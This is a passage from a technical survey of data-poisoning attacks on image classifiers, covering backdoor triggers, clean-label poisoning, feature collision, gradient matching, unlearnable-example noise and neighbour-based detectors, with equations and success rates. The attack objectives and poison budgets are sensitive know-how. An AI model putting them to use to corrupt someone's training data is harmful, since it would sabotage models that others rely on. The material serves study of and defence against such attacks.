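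In the extra-input model, raising the score from −3 to +3 requires $v\alpha = 6$. A model trained with a trigger of strength 1 needs a weight of 6, while one trained with a trigger of strength 10 needs only 0.6. If the attacker can show the finished model only a strength-1 trigger, perhaps because a sticker has to fit on a road sign, the second model's score rises by only 0.6, to −2.4, and its answer doesn't change.

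Accuracy on clean inputs improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit affect the model's other weights less. Flynn and colleagues saw the same patterns in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, when they poisoned 5% of a training set made from two CIFAR-10 classes.

### Random flips and a patch compared

Khan and Abusaqer compared random label flips with the white-square patch described earlier. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They added the 3-by-3-pixel patch only to images outside class 0, the attacker's chosen class. Each cell with three figures gives the results at poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and a negative loss is a gain.

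| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost to flips | Points lost to patch | Patch success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.6 / 98.9 / 98.8 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.6 / 99.6 / 99.6 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75 | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
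| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.7 / 98.8 / 98.7 |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.65 | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.3 / 99.5 / 99.4 |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55 | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.2 / 100 / 100 |

At a given poison rate, both attacks introduce the same number of wrong labels, but the patch attack reduced the two linear models' accuracy much less than the flips did. This happened even though all of the patch attack's wrong labels are 0, and one-sided flips would normally do more damage than random ones. The extra-input model predicts the smaller loss in accuracy, since the square lets a linear model fit the wrong labels without changing how it treats clean images. But Khan and Abusaqer didn't relabel the same images without the square, so the experiment can't show how much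 of the difference comes from the square.

Flipped labels harmed the random forest least, but the patch worked on it almost every time. A vote among many trees cancels mistakes that differ from tree to tree, but the patch is in the same place in every poisoned image, so a tree can probably separate those images from the rest by checking a single corner pixel.

Small differences in the table mean little, because one test image changes a result by 0.05 points and the researchers used a single fixed random seed. Chance may explain why the support vector machine lost less accuracy on clothing with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. The experiment also can't show how few poisoned images are enough, because the attack already worked almost every time at the lowest rate, which was 400 images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the BadNets method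 was very effective on CIFAR-10 with about 75 of 50,000 images poisoned (0.15%).

Khan and Abusaqer didn't run a detector on the training data, so their results show only that the backdoor evades accuracy tests. Even a crude check can find relabelled images. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score how well the labels fitted in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the worst-fitting labels were poisoned, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

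### Why a trigger on correctly labelled images does little

An attacker could avoid that check by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to output, so that the labels are correct. If the content of a class 1 image gives it a score of +3 in the extra-input model, the model already gives the right label a 95% probability. The image therefore pulls on $v$ with a strength of only 0.05, about a twentieth of the pull from the relabelled image. The trigger gains some weight early in training, before the model has learned to recognise the content. But fitting these images never requires a $v$ large enough to override the content of an image from another class.

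Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by adding the BadNets trigger to as much as 25% of one class, or 1,250 images. They repeated the test with each of the ten classes as the target, and the attack success rate passed 50% for only one. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the same explanation for text, where training does little to connect a trigger with a label that the words already fit.

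Poisoning a far larger share of the images can work, but it leaves other evidence. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that the BadNets trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time once it was on 70% of the target class. Accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to about 85%, below that of any other class, so a defender who compared the classes would notice. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class in their own clean-label attack, the model misclassified all clean images of that class because it had come to rely entirely on the trigger.

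Physical objects usually fail as triggers in the same way. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) added correctly labelled photos of one person in sunglasses to a face-recognition dataset, to try to make the model mistake a second person in sunglasses for the first. For four of five pairs of people, this never worked, even when the photos made up 10% of the first person's images. For the fifth pair, it worked 81.5% of the time, but that model already made the mistake 26% of the time without any added photos. The researchers suspect that the first person's ordinary glasses looked like the sunglasses.

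### Making the content harder to learn

If the content of an image no longer predicts its label well, the model has more to gain from the trigger. Turner and colleagues changed each poisoned image $x$ before adding the trigger, while leaving its correct label $y$ alone. Their better method uses a separate, already trained classifier $f_\theta$ and looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x'),\, y)$$

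This is the image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that is hardest for the classifier to label correctly. $\varepsilon$ has to be small enough that a person still sees the right object.

With this change, 75 images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set) gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Without it, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. Overall accuracy didn't visibly change.

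Turner and colleagues then checked whether the model was using the trigger. Throughout training, the poisoned images had a low loss with the trigger and a high loss without it. The model therefore relied mainly on the trigger to fit these images and had not learned to recognise their altered content.

Removing an image's content works less well than the first method. Turner and colleagues also tried using a generative model to blend each image towards another class, but this tended to blur the image and produced a weaker backdoor. Adding a little random noise to the images usually strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to ignore the trigger unless the image has no other useful features. But at test time, the trigger has to override a clear picture of something else. An image altered by the first method contains misleading features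 of another class, so the model learns to follow the trigger even when the rest of the image indicates a different class.

Many training programs randomly flip and crop images to add variety, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Putting copies in all four corners fixed this, and the attack then worked better with the random changes than without them. A much fainter trigger no longer worked with 75 images but did with 300 or more. The attacker can also put a faint trigger in the training images and use the fully visible one later. Whenever the faint trigger worked at least 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost always.

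Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, derived an upper limit on how often a clean-label backdoor fails. The limit is lower when adding the trigger to target-class images leaves a clean model with little confidence in their correct label. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, used this result to explain why existing attacks did worse on AI-generated training images than on photographs. In one ten-class dataset, a clean model's average confidence was 0.33 on poisoned photographs and 0.45 on poisoned generated images. In a dataset of pets, however, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, so confidence can hardly be the whole explanation there.

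### Making the trigger easier to learn

Zeng and colleagues left the content alone and designed a better trigger. They pointed out that earlier triggers were arbitrary patterns with no connection to the target class. Narcissus looks for a single faint pattern $\delta$ that makes images of the target class $t$ look even more typical of it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \sum_{x\in D_t} \ell(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t)$$

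Here $D_t$ is a set of images from the target class, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. The attacker trains the stand-in model $f_{\text{sur}}$ first on other public images and then on $D_t$, so the attacker doesn't need any of the victim's data from other classes.

The Narcissus trigger works even though it makes the right label look more certain, which by the argument above should further weaken the poisoned images' effect on the model. It works because the clean images help the attacker. The trigger exaggerates features that clean images of the class also have, so ordinary training already makes the model more responsive to it, whereas an arbitrary trigger is absent from clean data and has to be learned entirely from poisoned examples. The poison still matters, since Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a model trained on clean data, apparently with the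 same trigger.

With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, a poison rate of 0.05%, Narcissus succeeded 97.36% of the time. In a dataset of famous faces, poisoning three of 12,454 images gave a success rate of 99.89%. These rates depend partly on the attacker tripling the trigger's strength at test time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, poisoning 50 of 100,000 images gave 85.81%. The BadNets trigger with wrong labels succeeded only 0.39% of the time on that dataset, so relabelling doesn't guarantee success when the poison rate is this low.

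Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, removed the need for a stand-in model or any data to design the trigger. They looked for a fixed pattern $\delta$ that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation in images, which they measured as

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the pixels of natural images vary together. A pattern scores highly if it points in directions where natural images vary little, the same directions that Flynn and colleagues found best for a backdoor. Computing $\Sigma$ would require data, so Yang and colleagues assumed only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The best pattern under that assumption makes every pixel as different as possible from the ones beside, above and below it. This gives a faint checkerboard of slightly lighter and darker pixels.

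The researchers changed each colour value by at most 10 out of 255 levels, or 16 for the larger ImageNet pictures.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poison rate | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
| Celebrity faces, 8 classes | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

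Poisoning a single CIFAR-10 image gave a success rate of 74.41%. Clean models assigned at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the response came almost entirely from the poison. The ImageNet result looks less impressive as a share of the target class, because the attacker had to alter 520 images, or 40% of that class. With 460 images, the success rate fell to 59.23%.

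Zeng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each compared their own attack with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Zeng and colleagues, 25 images | Yang and colleagues, 20 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets trigger, wrong labels | 88.12% | – |
| BadNets trigger, correct labels | 2.60% | – |
| Turner and colleagues | 3.21% | 0.57% |
| Narcissus | 97.36% | 0.53% |
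| Checkerboard | – | 95.72% |

The two BadNets rows use the same trigger and number of images, so comparing them shows how much the wrong labels contribute. The Narcissus row shows how unreliable comparisons between papers can be. Five fewer images are unlikely to explain a fall from 97% to below 1%. Yang and colleagues also used a different target class, limited the training change to 10 levels instead of 16, and didn't strengthen the trigger at test time. Even when they made the trigger 1.5 times as strong, Narcissus reached only 0.97%. The low figure for the attack by Turner and colleagues is less surprising, because their own experiments needed at least 75 images for good results.

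The checkerboard's success also depends on the victim's model. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time on four convolutional networks, the type used in most of these experiments. On two transformers, a newer type of network, it succeeded only 50% and 36% of the time. Those transformers were also less accurate on clean images, probably because 50,000 small pictures are too few to train them well from scratch. When Yang and colleagues took a transformer already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the poisoned ImageNet data, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, close to the 82% and 85% for two pretrained convolutional networks.

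## How can small changes mislead training when the labels are right?

Faint changes to correctly labelled training images can make a model misclassify an image that has no trigger added to it. Depending on how the attacker chooses them, these changes can cause an error on one particular image, stop the model from learning much, or leave it accurate but fragile. Random changes of the same size usually have almost no effect.

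### Random noise and aligned noise

Take a linear model that multiplies each of $d$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation $\delta$ changes its score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose each of the $d$ weights has the same size $m$, with some positive and some negative, and the attacker changes every input value by $e$, up or down. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, each change adds $em$ to the score, which rises by $emd$ in total. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only about $em\sqrt{d}$. Matching the signs therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far.

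A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ is 3,072 and aligned noise moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise. Suppose each weight is 0.05 in size and each colour value changes by 0.031, which is 8 of the 255 brightness levels and hard for a person to see. Aligned noise then moves the score by 4.8, enough to raise a probability of 12% to 94%. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by 0.09, which changes 12% to 11% or 13%.

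*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this argument to explain why evasion attacks work. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs, in which random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as chosen noise to fool a linear classifier even 1% of the time. The attacker also doesn't need full control of the noise's direction. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), an attacker who can only combine $m$ randomly selected directions out of $d$ needs noise about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the best possible noise, which is only about 10 times as large with 1% of the directions.

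Deep networks aren't linear, so these figures are only a guide. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output is noticeably nonlinear even close to an input, and more so in the direction of an evasion attack than in a random direction.

Noise also affects training more when it points the same way on different images because, as with flipped labels, aligned pushes on the weights add up while random ones mostly cancel. Across the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class, the combined effect is typically about 70 times that of the noise on one image if each image gets separate random noise, and 5,000 times if they all get identical noise. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that random noise on the training images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 94.45% to 94.11%.

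### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to make a model misclassify one chosen image. The attacker picks this target $t$, say a photo of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the model should confuse it with, say a photo of a dog. The poisoned image $p$ is the solution to

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

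Here $f(x)$ is the list of values the network computes for $x$ in its last layer before the output, so $\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2$ measures how far $x$ is from the target in feature space. The term $\beta\|x-b\|_2^2$ measures how far $x$ is from the base image in pixels, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the result looking more like the original dog. The attacker starts from the base image and alternates between moving towards the target in feature space and moving back towards the base image in pixels. Both distances can be small at once because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the features.

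A person who labels the resulting image sees a dog. Suppose the victim keeps a pretrained network's layers fixed and trains only a new output layer. That layer has to put the poisoned image on the dog side of its boundary. The fish image is at nearly the same point in feature space, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier of dogs and fish with 900 clean training images per class. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and the attack succeeded every time. The model misclassified the target with a median confidence of 99.6%, while its accuracy on other images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

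This perfect record is partly due to the set-up. The output layer had 2,048 weights per class and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poisoned image exactly. The attacker also knew the network and its parameters, though not the training data. An attacker could plausibly know these when the victim starts from a public model.

The attack became much harder when the victim retrained every layer. On a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poisoned image failed because retraining changed the early layers so that they no longer produced similar features for it and the target. The poisoned image's features moved back among those of its class, the target's features stayed where they were, and the decision boundary hardly moved.

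Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of about 50 different base images. This made it hard for the network to separate all the poisoned images from the target, so retraining pulled the target into the wrong class along with them. The attack got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the airplanes that the clean model had classified with the least confidence.

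### Gradient matching

Feature collision relies on features that stay roughly the same during the victim's training. If the victim starts from random parameters, the attacker has to plan for features the model hasn't learned yet. In principle, this means solving the nested problem from the first section.

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) approximated the poison's effect on training by simulating just two training steps after each change to the poison. It averaged the results over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poison wouldn't fit one network too closely. This was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch, but it required a lot of computation.

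Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approach. If attackers could change labels, they could simply add the target $x_t$ to the training set with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Training would then follow the gradient of that example:

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}})$$

A clean-label attacker can't add this example but can perturb $P$ other images so that together they produce a similar gradient:

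$$g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

In these formulas, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's full output, $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, and $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$. The attacker takes these images from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and chooses the perturbations $\delta_i$, within a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each colour value, to minimise

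$$1 - \frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The whole expression is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths removes the gradients' size, which varies too much during training for the attacker to match, and leaves only their direction.

A training step of size $\eta$ against a gradient $g$ changes the target's loss under the wrong label by about $-\eta\, g\cdot g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of that loss. As long as the combined gradient of the training data has a positive product with $g_t$, each small step makes the wrong label more likely, even though the target isn't in the training set. Geiping and colleagues proved a version of this. Their proof assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns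 them only for the parameters of a network already trained on clean data. In their experiment, the alignment still stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas it turned negative after an early phase of training on clean data.

Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes of at most 16 levels. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time and the feature-collision objective 1.25%. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and changes of at most 8 levels. They poisoned ImageNet in less than four hours on one graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days.

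The attacker has to anticipate how the victim will process the images. In one test, the success rate was 100% without random cropping and flipping, but fell to 32.5% when the victim used them. Designing the perturbations to survive such changes raised it to 91%. Success also depends on the victim's type of network. Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to design poisoned images, with changes limited to 8 levels. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on new copies of that network but only 8% of the time on VGG11, an older design. Designing the images on six networks of three types raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%.

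They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a Google service that trains models for customers without revealing how. The wrong label was the model's top answer in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them. This test allowed changes of up to 32 levels, which are easier to see.

### How much depends on the set-up

Papers on poisoning rarely test their attacks under the same conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reran several attacks, changing one condition at a time. Feature collision worked 92% of the time in a set-up close to the original, but only 51% with a more common training algorithm and random image flips and crops. Convex Polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space, fell from 88% to 19%.

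Just mirroring the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Some "clean-label" images were also visibly altered. In one rerun of feature collision, a cat became unrecognisable because the objective penalises large pixel changes but doesn't forbid them.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned whether the poison rate is a good measure of an attacker's effort. When they kept it at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates varied with no consistent trend. The poison rate used on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker needs on another.

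The benchmark allows changes of at most 8 levels and draws the targets and base images at random. The table gives attack success rates. In the "known network" and "unknown network" columns, the victim trains a new output layer on a fixed pretrained network. This is the same network the attacker used in the "known network" column, and a different one in the "unknown network" column.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
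| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |

Bullseye Polytope, a later attack related to Convex Polytope, almost always worked when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network and rarely worked otherwise. A company that builds on a popular public model is therefore much more exposed to this attack than one that builds on a private model.

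Gradient matching is the only attack in the table that often worked when networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, succeeding 26% of the time. Geiping and colleagues reported 90%, but the benchmark halves the permitted change and averages over three types of network. The same conditions hurt Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, which succeeded 86% of the time in a rerun of its original set-up and 1% of the time with training from scratch on CIFAR-10.

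### Noise that leaves little to learn

Instead of aiming at one image, an attacker can perturb the training set so that the model learns little from it. Researchers mostly study this as a form of protection, in which people add noise to their own photos before posting them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed a method that solves

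$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

For each image, the inner minimization finds the faint noise that makes the correct label easiest for a stand-in model to predict. The outer minimization trains that model on the perturbed images. The procedure alternates between the two, training the model only briefly each time, until the model makes almost no errors on the perturbed images.

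The noise ruins the model by making the right answer easier. A model trained on these images soon gives the right labels by responding to the noise. Examples that already fit their labels change the parameters little, so the model then learns little about what a bird or a truck looks like. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), which adapts the idea to models that handle both images and text, describes the noise as a shortcut. The shortcut is useless on new images because they don't have the noise.

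Changes of up to 8 levels on every training image lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.77% to 19.93%, where guessing would give 10%. The same noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 94.42% to 18.89%, so the data's owner doesn't need to know which network the other party will use. One noise pattern per class, instead of one per image, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%.

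Huang and colleagues also tested random noise. Adding separate noise to each image again had little effect. Adding one pattern per class prevented the model from learning, because every image in a class then carried the same clue to its label. This took effect only after about 15 epochs, so a victim who stopped training by then could avoid it.

Noise computed separately for each image to make it harder to classify didn't stop models from learning, but later work found a version that does. In an experiment described below, noise that pushes images towards chosen wrong classes lowered accuracy to 22.5%. The model presumably learns to link features of one class with the label of another.

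All these results depend on perturbing nearly the whole training set. When Huang and colleagues left a random 20% of the images clean, the model reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when it was trained on the clean 20% alone. The perturbed images therefore helped slightly, which limits the use of such noise for sabotage.

The result is more useful to someone protecting a whole category of images. When Huang and colleagues perturbed only the bird images, the model failed to recognise birds but still recognised the other classes. In a face-recognition dataset, they perturbed all the photos of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others clean. The model then recognised clean photos of the 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. But it could still often tell whether two photos showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from everyone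 else.

Researchers still disagree about why the noise works so well. A common explanation is that the noise is a clue so simple that even a linear classifier could use it. This simplicity can also reveal the noise to a detector. Zhu and colleagues argue that the explanation is incomplete. Linear classifiers trained on such images still reached more than 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while deep networks sometimes fell to about 10%. Some effective kinds of noise also aren't simple enough for a linear classifier to use.

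One proposed explanation is that small changes to the training images reduce the mutual information between the features a trained network computes for clean images and those it computes for perturbed ones. Mutual information measures how much one set of values reveals about another. Across the methods tested, those that reduced accuracy more also tended to reduce mutual information more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. New noise designed to lower mutual information reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. These results fit the explanation, but a correlation across about ten methods can't show that lost information causes the failure. A network that has learned poor features for clean images would probably show low mutual information anyway.

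### Ways to undo the noise

A victim can recover much of the lost accuracy with adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion attacks. At each step, the victim changes every training image, within a radius $\rho$, to raise the model's loss as much as possible, then trains on the changed images. This disrupts the shortcut and forces the model to use features that small changes don't remove.

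In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They also designed a more robust noise that keeps the loss low even after the victim perturbs the images. Both kinds of noise changed each colour value by up to 8 levels. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Radius of adversarial training | No noise | Error-minimising noise | Robust noise |
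| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 1 level | 93.74% | 22.08% | 28.21% |
| 2 levels | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 3 levels | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% |
| 4 levels | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

At 4 levels, adversarial training almost completely cancelled the error-minimising noise, but it also lowered accuracy on unperturbed data by 5 points, which gives a victim who doesn't suspect poisoning a reason not to use it.

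The robust noise held up better, but it can't make an example easier to fit if the victim's radius is at least as large as the noise. In that case, the victim's perturbation can be $-\delta_i$, which restores the original image, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on the clean image. The robust noise worked in this experiment partly because it was at least twice as large as the victim's radius.

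Pretraining can also weaken the noise's effect. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on perturbed data. On CIFAR-10, it reached 61.82% accuracy with error-minimising noise and 84.10% without it. On CIFAR-100, it reached 55.53% with the noise and 55.73% without it. The pretrained network already had useful features for recognising objects, so the noise was no longer the easiest way to predict the right label. As Li and colleagues replaced more of its layers with untrained ones, the noise gradually regained its effect.

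They then designed noise for pretrained networks. They used one pattern per class and required, for example, that adding the truck pattern to a picture of a bird make the model classify it as a truck. Each pattern acts much like a trigger, strong enough to override the features the pretrained network detects in the picture. This reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.40%. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large models trained on both images and text may resist existing methods better than smaller ones, because of their size and more extensive training.

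### Accurate but fragile models

Some noise avoids the drop in accuracy that would alert the victim, and instead makes the model easier to fool later.

An early version of this attack targets victims who already use adversarial training. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) explains the attack with a simple model of the data, where each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Adversarial training normally teaches a classifier to ignore the weak features, since a small perturbation can reverse them. The attacker adds noise that strengthens the weak features in the direction of the correct label. They then appear to survive the victim's perturbations, so the classifier keeps using them.

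On CIFAR-10, with both the noise and the adversarial training limited to 8 levels, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1% on clean images but fell from 47.0% to 35.4% under a standard set of evasion attacks. A victim who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved. Raising the adversarial training limit to 14 levels brought accuracy under attack back up to 48.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%.

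He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Poisoning*, extended the idea to victims who train normally. Their attacker can perturb the whole training set but doesn't know the victim's model. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\; \ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) - \operatorname{tr}(H^\top H)$$

The two losses keep a stand-in model accurate on both clean and poisoned images. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the poisoned image's pixels, which describe how sharply the loss curves around that image. $\operatorname{tr}(H^\top H)$ is the sum of the squares of these derivatives, and the minus sign means the attacker wants this sum to be large. In practice, the attacker alternates between training the stand-in model on the two losses and adjusting $\delta$ to increase the curvature.

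When the loss curves sharply around an image, a small change to the image can raise the loss a lot. If changing the image by $h$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}ch^2$, a change of 0.1 adds 0.01 when the curvature $c$ is 2, but adds 1 when $c$ is 200. Testing on unaltered images doesn't reveal the difference, because the loss there is the same in both cases.

The table compares models trained on clean and poisoned data. The last two columns give the average size of the smallest change that DeepFool, an evasion attack, needed to alter the model's answer, as a percentage of the image's size. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

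| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data | Smallest change, clean data | Smallest change, poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% | 72% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 74% | 73% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 1.24% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 1.19% | 0.32% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% | 88% | 5.39% | 1.10% |

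The attack worked as He and colleagues intended on TinyImageNet, where accuracy almost didn't change and the model became about three times as easy to fool. On the other datasets, accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points. A victim who knows what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 would notice a 14-point drop, but one with a new dataset might have no baseline.

The poisoned models were also more sensitive to random noise. Adding it to the CIFAR-10 test images lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned one's from 75% to 45%. An attacker who can't tamper with a camera's images might therefore still rely on fog or poor lighting to cause mistakes, although He and colleagues tested only artificial noise.

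Adversarial training only partly repaired this damage, although it had nearly cancelled the effect of error-minimising noise. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it raised the smallest change that fooled the poisoned model from 0.39% to 0.79%, still below the 1.24% for clean data. He and colleagues raised the figure to 1.54% by penalising curvature directly during training, but this reduced accuracy to 71%. These results may not carry over to better-trained models, because their clean ResNet-18 reached only 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the one trained by Huang and colleagues reached almost 95%.

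## What traces do detectors look for?

Most detectors give every training example a suspicion score. The defender removes the examples that score above some threshold and trains on the rest. Every score relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones, and the defender usually has to compute the scores from data that already contain the poison.

### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

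A flipped label leaves a picture among others of its true class in feature space, so most of its neighbours have a different label. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, write this as

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of example $i$, and the bracket counts 1 when a neighbour's label $y_j$ differs from $y_i$. Suppose the 20 nearest neighbours of a dog picture are labelled as 16 dogs, 3 cats and 1 horse. With its correct label, the picture scores 4/20, or 0.2. If an attacker relabels it as a cat, it scores 17/20, or 0.85, and a defender who removes everything above 0.5 catches it.

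The check assumes that most neighbours have correct labels. If the attacker also relabels 10 of those 16 dogs as cats, only 7 of the 20 neighbours still have a different label from the picture, which passes with a score of 0.35. The check also needs a feature space that places similar content together, and its accuracy depends heavily on which feature space the defender uses.

Dey and Islam tested detectors on FLIP, the attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), which plants a backdoor by flipping well-chosen labels without altering any images. The attack flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The neighbour score, computed on features from a public network not trained on those labels, had an AUROC of 0.986 when the attacker wanted trucks with the trigger classified as deer, and 0.967 when they wanted dogs with the trigger classified as cats.

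The same idea can expose some perturbed images with correct labels. In feature collision, a poisoned frog image lies close to the target airplane image in feature space, so most of its neighbours are airplanes. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) removed every image whose label differed from the most common label among its neighbours. They recommend using more than twice as many neighbours as there are poisoned images, so that the poisoned images can't outnumber those from the target's class. With 5,000 neighbours, the method found 799 of 800 poisoned images and removed only 0.6% of the clean ones.

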